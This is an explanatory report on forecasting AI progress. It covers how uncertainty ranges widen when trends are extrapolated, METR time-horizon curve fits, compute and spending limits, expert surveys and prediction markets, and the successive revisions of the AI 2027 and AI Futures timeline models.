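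Suppose someone has three years of AI data in half-yearly steps, with a doubling time of 4.3 months and a *K* of half a doubling. The 95% range for growth over the next three years is then about 15-fold to 7,200-fold. The slope's credible interval alone gave 130-fold to 850-fold. In dates, the wider range is plus or minus about 19 months.

That value of *K* is invented, and it may be too low. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, with a yearly *K* of roughly three-quarters of the average yearly improvement. In this example, *K* is half a doubling per half-year, which works out to a yearly *K* of only a quarter of the yearly growth. But the pattern may not hold for AI, because even DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in their data, improved less than half as fast on a logarithmic scale as METR's task time horizons.

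### Backtests on other technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and beer. Moving year by year through the historical data, they used only the five most recent yearly changes to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Ranges based on the simple formula should therefore have been about 40% wider. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that tend to persist, so an unusually good year is often followed by another. They added a parameter for this persistence, and a value of 0.63 matched the errors well at nearly all horizons. With six past steps, that value would raise the 12 in the table above to 20.

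They chose 0.63 because it fitted the errors, which makes the match less impressive. Estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25. Still, a single value could easily have failed to fit all 20 horizons. Forecasts also improved with longer histories, up to the 16 years tested, as expected if rates of progress are fairly stable. At horizons beyond 11 years, there was some sign that progress was slower than forecast.

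A bigger problem is that Farmer and Lafond chose their technologies with hindsight. They started with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole history, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. The backtests therefore show how wide a range should be for a technology that turns out to keep improving. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation.

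An earlier paper, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), compared six forecasting formulas on 62 technologies. It used fixed trend lines, and according to Farmer and Lafond, its short-term forecasts were less accurate on average than those of the random walk.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) extended the random-walk method to Wright's law, under which costs fall by a constant percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. Across 51 technologies, the forecast errors were about the same as those from extending the cost trend over time, because production usually grows exponentially. The comparison favored Wright's law, since its forecasts used the true later production figures. Way and colleagues also used true later production when they applied Wright's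 law to energy technologies, and most later costs of solar power, wind power and batteries fell inside the 95% ranges.

The method also did better than experts at forecasting the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021), the ranges from statistical models contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. But all the methods underestimated progress for almost all of the technologies, probably because policies and markets had changed across the whole energy sector. When one cause pushes many forecasts off in the same direction, pooling more technologies reduces the error less than it would if the errors were independent.

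A range around a single trend can miss that the trend will level off. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, split the cost of wind power into parts. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, while the other costs of building a wind farm haven't fallen. If both patterns continue, the total cost will level off at around $35 per megawatt-hour, whereas a simple exponential trend would keep falling forever.

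### What is different about AI data

AI forecasters have only a short history of data to work from. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the full paper on METR's original measurements, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) fitted their trend to 12 frontier models released over six years. Growth seemed to speed up in 2024 and 2025, but only seven of the models were from those years, and the researchers had low confidence in a trend based on those seven alone.

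Testing more models from the same period makes the slope more certain if the trend is a fixed line, but helps little if it is a random walk. In a random walk, the estimated slope is the average change per step, which is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of steps. The models in between therefore add nothing to that estimate. They help to estimate *K*, but only a longer history makes the slope much more certain.

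The formula also assumes equal steps, but AI models come out at irregular intervals. A forecaster can handle this by measuring *τ* and *m* in years and using a yearly *K*. *τ* should start from the release of the last model measured. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and that it may take a while to publish results or skip a release. If the newest model on a chart came out four months ago, a forecast for a year from now reaches 16 months beyond the data.

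A model may score too high because it happened to suit a few of the long tasks. This measurement error makes the series jump up and then fall back with the next model, so it doesn't carry over. A forecaster who takes every jump for real progress will overestimate *K* and get a range that widens too fast. With so few models, it is hard to tell measurement error from lasting shocks.

The random-walk formula leaves out errors that all the models share, because subtracting one score from the next cancels them. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will handle month-long tasks has to add these shared errors separately.

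Many trend estimates also include only models that set a record. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks into one scale and fits a line to models that were the best available at release. The slope is 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

A record can only rise, so a series of records leaves out disappointing models and shows a period without progress as a gap between points rather than a low point. This probably makes *K* too small. The newest record is also a risky starting point for a forecast, because the highest measured score is more likely than most to have been inflated by luck. Forecasting the record also differs from forecasting the next model's score, which may well be lower.

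### What the shaded bands include

The shaded band around the trend line on Kwa and colleagues' main chart is a 95% confidence interval from the same kind of bootstrap that METR uses for single models. The same procedure gives the interval of 166 to 240 days around their doubling time of 207 days. It uses the same 12 models in every resample, so neither interval allows for the chance that a different set of models would have given a different line. Charts of AI progress often have shaded bands, which readers could easily mistake for forecast ranges.

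Kwa and colleagues also estimated when AI would reach a task time horizon of one month, which they define as 167 working hours. They varied more of the inputs for this forecast and got a central estimate of mid-2029, with an 80% range about two years wide.

| Source of error | Shaded band | Range for the one-month date |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks, luck in attempts | yes | yes |
| Choice of models | no | yes |
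| Noise in human times | no | yes |
| Weighting of tasks and similar choices | no | partly |
| Scatter of a future model around the line | no | no |
| Shocks that carry over | no | no |
| Change in the underlying trend | no | no |
| Difference between test tasks and real work | no | no |

Kwa and colleagues say that the last two rows account for most of their uncertainty, and that real forecasts will have larger errors than their extrapolation. Shocks that carry over would add uncertainty even without those two. The random walk alone gives an 80% range of almost three years, assuming six years of data, a target a little over four years away and the same invented *K* of half a doubling per half-year.

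## What limits how far a trend can be extrapolated?

The ranges in the previous section are all based on the assumption that growth stays exponential, at an uncertain rate. Curves of other shapes fit the same data but give very different forecasts within a few years of the last measurement.

### Four curves through the same points

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four curves to METR's results, keeping the rest of the analysis the same. Each curve describes how ability rises with a model's release date, on a scale where a straight line means the task time horizon grows exponentially. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches two thresholds at 50% success, with 95% credible intervals.

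| Curve | Parameters | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth) | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic (accelerating growth) | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law (can speed up or slow down) | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
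| S-curve (with a ceiling) | 4 | almost never | almost never |

Moss compared the four fits using leave-one-out cross-validation, which hides one result at a time, and scored each fit by summing the log probabilities it assigned to the hidden results. The scores were within about 6 points of each other, which Moss considers too close to favor any one curve. The test could hardly have separated the curves, because every hidden result comes from a period in which they nearly coincide.

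New data may not soon show which curve is right. The three rising curves give ranges for when the time horizon will reach one month, and these overlap from March to October 2028, so reaching it that summer would fit all three. The straight line and the quadratic reach the 125-year threshold two and a half years apart. A forecaster who thinks these two equally likely needs a 95% range of nearly five years, about twice as wide as the range for the straight line alone.

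A METR researcher replied that some of the curves looked unlikely to fit the older models, going back to GPT-2 in 2019. Moss added the older data, and the four totals came out within about 3 points. The older models introduce a visible bend that no single smooth curve follows well. Korenblit, a data science student, fitted a line with one bend, which fell in early 2024, but this line fitted only slightly better than a straight one. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The estimated date barely moved from where Moss's prior beliefs had put it, so the data provided almost no information about the date.

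### Every exponential levels off, but when?

Nothing grows exponentially forever. An epidemic slows once most people have caught the disease, so the total number of cases follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. The early part of a sigmoid looks just like an exponential. At the inflection point, halfway up, the yearly increase starts to shrink.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that AI may already have passed this point. They fitted a sigmoid to the task time horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and got an inflection date of 6 June 2025. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison is biased towards the sigmoid, because METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised the same error used in the comparison. They acknowledge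 this problem and present the sigmoid as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast.

The paper's sigmoid forecast soon failed. A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection date with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve that passes close to it must level off below about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper, and even the lower end of METR's interval for its time horizon is 5.3 hours, above that limit.

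Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which ability is the product of two technologies, the base model and its training in step-by-step reasoning, and each follows its own sigmoid. In their model, reasoning reaches its inflection point in June 2026, and the forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July. If time horizons had doubled every seven months after GPT-5, they would have reached about 7 hours by July. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in May was already at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

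The idea of multiplying technologies is still useful because it shows that extending the trend line assumes further breakthroughs. Each technology can level off while the total keeps climbing, provided that a new one arrives in time. Ge and colleagues analyse a simplified case with *k* technologies whose inflection points are a time *α* apart. Their approximation implies that, at time *x* between the first and last inflection points, the total grows at a rate of about *k* − *x*/*α*, which falls steadily to zero. On METR's logarithmic chart, the line would bend downwards long before the plateau. Moss's power-law curve could have bent that way, but the fit did not support growth slower than exponential.

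Scott Alexander replied to the paper in May 2026 with *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* on Astral Codex Ten. He agrees that every exponential levels off, but points out that we can't tell from this when it will happen. His examples include United Nations demographers, who kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to stabilise, and energy forecasters, who kept predicting that solar installations would stop accelerating. Alexander picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. Another example, the airspeed record, did level off, at about 3,500 km/h.

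For a trend whose causes are a mystery, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If it has lasted *T* years, the probability that it lasts at least *t* more is

$$\frac{T}{T+t}$$

Counting from 2019, *T* was seven years. The median remaining time is therefore also seven years, and the chance of the trend ending within two years is 2/9, or 22%. The 80% range runs from nine months to 63 years, so the formula hardly narrows down when the trend will end.

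The result also depends on when the trend began, which Alexander takes to be the last time it changed shape. If it last changed in early 2024, as Korenblit's fit suggests, it had lasted only a little over two years when he wrote, and the chance of another change within two years, in either direction, rises to nearly half. The rule assumes that the observer sees the trend at a random point in its lifetime, but people tend to write about trends that have lasted long enough to attract attention. Alexander reserves the rule for people who know nothing about a trend's causes, and some causes of the AI trend can be measured.

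### Compute and what it depends on

The easiest cause to measure is computing power, or compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link its growth to that of the task time horizon. In their model, ability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, *A*. Researchers improve the algorithms through experiments, which use compute *E*:

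$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here *β* reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and *λ* reflects how much extra experiments help. For *A* to grow at a steady percentage rate, *E*^*λ* must grow as fast as *A*^*β*, so *A* grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as *E*. The growth rates of training compute and algorithms are then both proportional to the growth rate of total compute. If the time horizon is a power law in their product, halving the growth rate of total compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

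Whitfill and colleagues combined this with OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. Compared with the plain trend, their forecast delays a one-month time horizon at 50% success by four years, from 2029 to 2033, and at 80% success by seven years. The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone comes later, so more of the growth it requires falls in the slow period.

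The evidence given for the power law comes from two families of models and shows some flattening at the top. Strict proportionality also fits the last few years badly. *METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons began to grow about tenfold a year, although compute growth had not risen above its usual three- to fourfold. A compute slowdown would probably still slow progress, but how much is hard to predict.

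Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated that the largest feasible training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's. The table compares the paper's estimates for 2030 with later figures, with chips counted in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Input | Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for one training run in 2030 | Later figures |
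|---|---|---|
| Compute | growth of 4× a year can continue | 5× a year since 2020 |
| Power | 2–45 gigawatts across several sites, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ operations | OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in all at the end of 2025 and forecasts a low double-digit figure for 2027 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents, enough for 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | about 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025; new capacity grows 2.5× a year |
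| Data | enough for 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | public text could run out before 2027 |
| Spending | hundreds of billions of dollars, if companies are willing | AI investment worldwide approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026 |

In 2024 Epoch AI expected power to run short first. It assumed that the best-supplied US company would have about 10 of 30 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity in 2030. OpenAI expects to reach that level in 2027, so if the data centres open on schedule, the 2024 estimate was too cautious. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, so developers must already have started on most of the capacity they'll use in 2028.

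Money now looks like the tighter limit. The same dashboard shows training costs rising 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rising about 1.5-fold. Together, these account for the fivefold annual growth in training compute. If spending stopped rising, compute would grow only 1.5-fold a year, and under Whitfill and colleagues' proportional rule, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to about 16 months.

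Analysts expect spending to flatten. They forecast that the largest cloud companies will invest $777 billion in 2026 and then $1.1–1.2 trillion in every year from 2027 to 2030, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. This looks much like the solar forecasts that Alexander mocks, but only so much of an economy can go into one technology. Goldman Sachs projects that AI investment will reach 2.8% of US GDP in 2028, which is within the 2–5% range at which earlier investment booms peaked. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's plans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

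The leading companies can outgrow the rest of the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI used 15–20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. To sustain fourfold growth after that, global AI investment would have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. If investment grew more slowly, progress would still continue, because the stock of chips would keep growing and the chips would keep improving.

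Single training runs face a similar limit. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report for Google DeepMind, estimates that the largest run uses about 2.5% of installed capacity. Training compute is growing 5× a year and new capacity 2.5×, so that share doubles every year. At that rate, one run of the usual length would need every AI chip in the world by about 2031. This limit is compatible with Epoch AI's statement in November that current trends "appear set to continue through 2030", but it leaves little room for them to continue after that.

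Data is harder to judge. *AI in 2030* predicts that AI-generated training data, along with images and video, will make up for the shortage of text. But a forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, says text is likely to be "in a lot of trouble" for the training runs of 2028–2030.

### What could make the trend steeper

A new training method can raise ability faster than compute grows. Developers did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Spending on such a method can grow quickly while it is a small part of the training budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budget. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted in early 2026 that growth in ability would return to its earlier, slower pace that year or the next, unless another source of rapid growth emerged.

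AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* gives a reason for acceleration that has more to do with the measure itself. People split a twenty-year project into stages, and they use the same planning and organising skills for projects of any length. An AI that learned these skills might therefore need fewer new ones to extend its time horizon from a year to 100,000 years than from a second to a day, although the two steps are about the same size on a logarithmic chart. Its time horizon could even become infinite while its ability remained finite. The argument that all exponentials level off is much stronger for chips and money than for a measure like this.

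AI could also speed up its own development. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that at the early-2026 pace, models would reach a six-month time horizon by early 2028, probably enough to double the speed of research inside AI companies. How much this matters depends on what limits research. Whitfill and colleagues assume the limit is compute for experiments, in which case millions of automated researchers would add little. Phil Trammell, in an article listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, suggests that the difficulty of dividing research among so many workers and recombining the results could also limit the speedup.

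Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolating from present abilities understates later change. Trends work well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but much of the future economic value will come from tasks it can't yet do. For example, the AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do didn't mention programming, mathematics or image generation. Erdil makes the same objection to the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add 0.7% to output over ten years, which is based on the share of tasks exposed to existing kinds of AI system.

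Mathematics has since become a good example. In September 2025, *AI in 2030* listed proving a substantive new theorem unaided among the tasks on which AI showed little improvement with scale. Thirteen months later, OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch.

Erdil instead starts from the human brain, which shows that about 10²⁴ operations of learning are enough if the algorithm is good. Developers already have that much compute but lack the algorithm. Erdil supposes that the compute needed to find it lies between the amount already used, 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, a physical upper bound on what evolution could have used, and assigns equal probability to each factor of ten in between. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the 15 to 19 remaining factors of ten, which gives a chance of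 up to 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then adds that several omissions make the true figure higher. The result depends heavily on the upper bound. If it were 10³⁶ instead of 10⁴⁵, and 10³⁰ operations had already been used, the chance before halving would be 50%.

Others at Epoch AI have argued that progress will be slower. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will expand in steps, waiting for returns before each new one, and that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. Buying chips takes half a year and building a data centre takes one to two years, but building a new chip factory takes four or five. By this estimate, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035 rather than 2030. There is little sign of the delay yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that Anthropic's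 compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. However, the longest waits would come at larger scales than either company has reached.

### Tests for models that do not exist yet

Even if growth continued exactly on trend, forecasters might be unable to confirm it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a suite with more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer as the previous one, but the best models outgrew it within months. If the longest tasks in a suite are four times as long as the best model's time horizon, and that horizon doubles every four months, it will match the longest tasks in eight months.

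A one-month threshold is two and a half doublings beyond that suite's 30-hour limit, and a threshold of 125 working years is about 13 doublings beyond it. METR could pay people to spend a month on a task, though it would be expensive. Nobody can time a person on a task that takes 125 years, so the dates in Moss's table for that threshold refer to a score on a test that nobody could build in the same way.

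This limit is separate from the other two. More data on past models would help determine the shape of the curve, and new power stations or cheaper chips would let compute grow for longer, but neither would provide a harder test.

### Where forecasters stop

Few forecasters say how far they would trust their own extrapolations. The table gives the clearest statements.

| Source | Furthest point | Reason for stopping | Kind of limit |
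|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | training compute in 2030 | larger runs would need vastly more power and chip production | physical and economic |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | 2030, on tests that already show progress | other abilities have no trend to extend, and existing tests may miss the hardest tasks | missing tests |
| *METR Time Horizons* | early 2028 | AI would be speeding up research enough to bend the curve | change in the cause of growth |
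| Ge and colleagues | no forecast of their own | the data can't rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth | statistical |

In *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a METR researcher gives the most explicit limit on extending METR's trend, advising against going much past a time horizon of one work-month, which AI would reach between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029 on the trends of the time. Beyond that point, the researcher expects AI to be automating much of AI research, while compute growth may slow around 2030. The longest defended forecasts are therefore about six years for compute, five for scores on existing tests, and two to four for the task time horizon.

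The same researcher still gives a median date of the end of 2029 for AI that is better than people at more than 95% of intellectual work. The trend line alone isn't enough to derive that date, because it doesn't show how long a task time horizon such an AI would need.

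## How are probabilities put on milestones that lie years away?

To date a milestone such as AI that can replace all of a company's programmers, forecasters must judge how far along the trend it lies and what might change the trend before then. Survey researchers collect these judgements from many experts, and forecasting platforms pool them from anyone who wants to compete. Modellers split the question into smaller guesses and combine them by computer.

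### Surveys of AI researchers

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the largest survey of this kind in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In autumn 2023 they got answers from 2,778 people who had recently published in at least one of six leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those they contacted.

Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve. Half named the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave a probability for each of three fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three points, then averaged the fitted probabilities for each future year. The "median" of 2047 is the year in which this average reaches 50%, which may differ from the middle respondent's answer.

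| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform humans at every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labour | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

How the question was asked made a large difference. For machines that outperform humans at every task, the average forecast reached 50% after 17 years when people were given probabilities and asked for years, and after 34 years when they were given years and asked for probabilities. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

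The gap between the milestones for tasks and for full automation of labour, which was more than sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023, also remains unexplained. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about labour, people were asked when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some people may also have estimated when companies would adopt the machines, although the question was about when full automation would be feasible.

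The date of 2116 also depends heavily on the fitted curve. It is 93 years after the survey, but respondents who were given fixed dates usually gave no probabilities beyond 50 years, so the later probabilities come from the gamma curve. That curve always rises to 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view that full automation may never happen.

The uncertainty band around the 2023 average is narrower than the one for 2022 only because more people answered, not because they agreed more. According to Sarma and colleagues, the 2023 survey was still the most recent large one in early 2026. Its age matters because the 50% date for AI outperforming humans at every task moved by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

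### Platforms and panels

On Metaculus, people forecast a date by shaping a probability curve over a range of years, and can leave some probability beyond the last year shown. The site combines the curves, giving recent ones more weight, and scores forecasters once the answer is known. On Manifold, a share in "yes" pays out if the event happens by a stated date, so its price works as a probability. Markets on the same event with different cut-off dates give different points on the same distribution.

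At the end of 2025, an aggregate of Metaculus and Manifold forecasts gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything, by 2030. This figure comes from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the AI Futures Project's current model. It is 17 years earlier than the survey's 2047, but the platforms use different definitions and their forecasts were made two years later. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on definitions like those on Metaculus have also shortened, from 50 years away to five.

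Forecasting platforms reward accuracy, but the incentive is weak for distant milestones because a forecaster may have to wait until 2040 to be scored on a question about 2040.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) instead puts new questions to the same group of experts over time. It also includes superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events in many fields. Keeping the same members makes it easier to tell whether opinions have changed or different people are answering. Grace and colleagues had to check in 2023 whether a change in respondents had affected their results, because they had expanded their survey from two conferences to six publication venues. They found no notable effect.

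### What an average can hide

Suppose five experts are sure that a milestone will arrive between 2027 and 2031, and five others are sure that it will arrive between 2060 and 2080. Their average probability reaches 50% at the end of 2031 and stays there until 2060. Adding an eleventh expert to the early group puts the median of this averaged forecast in 2031, while adding one to the late group puts it at about 2062. Averaging the ten experts' median dates instead gives about 2050, which all ten consider impossible.

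Publishing the individual curves next to the average solves this problem, and Grace and colleagues did so for a random sample of respondents. The experts may not notice how much they disagree. Their answers varied widely, but 44% of those asked thought they did not disagree much with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform humans at every task.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

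The scenario *AI 2027* came with a simulation of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the forecast's two methods takes METR's trend in the length of tasks that AIs can complete with 80% reliability and extends it until it reaches the length a superhuman coder would need.

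Forecasters gave most of the model's inputs as distributions. According to AI Futures Project, one expert's 80% range for the required task time horizon ran from 16 to 4,000 working hours, centred on about six weeks. The doubling time had a median of 4.5 months and an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each input, calculates an arrival date and repeats this many times. If 30% of the runs reach the milestone before 2028, the model's probability of reaching it before then is 30%.

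The most important choice was the shape of the curve. The forecasters gave about 45% of the probability to growth in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months, then *n* doublings take

$$d\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}) = 10d\,(1 - 0.9^n)$$

The table applies this to the central doubling time and a starting task time horizon of 15 minutes. It leaves out the model's allowances for delays and for AI speeding up research.

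| Required 80% task time horizon | Doublings | Months at a steady pace | Months if each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 1,200 years | 23 | 104 | 41 |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 |

Eli Lifland's 80% range for the requirement went as high as 1,200 years because he wasn't sure that METR's tasks were a good stand-in for real work.

The more complex method starts from the date when AI is forecast to match the best people on RE-Bench, then adds time for the differences between that benchmark and real work. In the full analysis, the median was October 2027 for Nikola Jurkovic, a METR researcher, and December 2028 for Lifland. The average for three forecasters at the company FutureSearch was January 2032.

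In June 2025 titotal, the pen name of a computational physicist, published a long critique. With the accelerating curve, the task time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever the starting level, as the last row of the table shows. Titotal found little justification for that curve and noted that the forecasters had treated the 10% as exact. Other curves fitted METR's data just as well, as Moss later found too. Titotal also pointed out that the simulation used the forecasters' own estimates instead of the published curve fit for RE-Bench.

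AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts several of these points. The team paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and corrected the errors the two had found. These corrections and some smaller fixes of the team's own moved Lifland's median in the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. A bug in how the model calculated AI's effect on the speed of research accounted for nine months of the shift.

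The team still defends the accelerating curve and would now give it more than 45%. They argue that an AI much more capable than people must have an infinite task time horizon. That is a reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it doesn't show that acceleration has begun or that 10% is the right rate.

Titotal also warned against basing life decisions on models with so little support. The team replied that people can't avoid making assumptions about AI when they decide things like whether to go to law school, and it thinks a flawed model is better than intuition alone.

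### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

In December 2025 the team published the AI Futures Model, a simulation that tracks the leading company's computing power and staff, and how much AI helps them. The model uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would need. It then simulates AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, until AI can replace the researchers too.

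With Lifland's central inputs, a superhuman coder arrives in December 2031, about five years later than with the old model's accelerating curve. Two of those years come from AI having a smaller effect on research before then. Revised inputs, slower growth in compute and staff, and the need for compute to run experiments add about a year each. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says these modelling changes moved the team's views more than new evidence had. A range from one simulation can't account for later corrections to the model itself.

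The forecasters therefore adjust the results by hand. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for an Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and data might run short. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his from 2029 to 2030. By April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues had moved their forecasts earlier, and his median was mid-2028.

In August Lifland and colleagues added two ways to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. Each forecaster gives the three methods weights, and the model mixes their distributions. A simple version of the speed-up method assumes that the speed-up factor minus one grows exponentially. If the factor is *u* today, has to reach *U* and its excess over one doubles every *D* months, the wait in months is

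$$D \log_2 \frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a factor of 2 today, a factor of 20 at the milestone and a doubling time of 5 months, which put the milestone 21 months away, in about May 2028. The wait falls to 13 months if today's factor is 4, as Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey, and rises to 44 months if it is 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo about the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be. The team acknowledges that it may have unconsciously preferred inputs that confirmed its views.

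The biggest revision came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the probability of such a speed-up had been below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model.

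The team then kept only the model runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. It was later in runs that also had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because these had slower growth over the summer. Filtering can only select from futures the model can produce, and the team hasn't worked out why the model was wrong. The 1.7-fold figure is also uncertain, since at the low end of METR's range the speed-up would be only about 1.2-fold.

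In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for AI that could do all white-collar work was 2031. By January 2026, it had moved to 2035. Ten months later, the team gave such AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

### Median, mode and mean

Suppose a milestone has a 10% chance of happening each year until it happens. The mode, or most likely single year, is the first. The median is in the seventh year, and the mean wait is ten years.

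A scenario can be set earlier than its authors' median, as *AI 2027* was. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when work began and 2028 by publication. The team kept 2027 because it was still his mode and, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says, changing it would have been annoying. The post suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. A team member's comment on *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* quotes the website's first footnote, which says the scenario shows "something like our mode".

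Even the most likely year is only one of many possibilities, and the same is true of the events in the AI 2027 story. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the goals that the AIs end up with in the story.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several newspapers for comparing the mode of the old forecast with a later result for median inputs. Running a model once with every input at its median can give a different date from the median of many runs. Suppose a project has three stages, and each takes one year with 60% probability and four years with 40%. The median for each stage is one year, so a run with median inputs takes three years. But all three stages take one year only 22% of the time, and the median for the whole project is six years.

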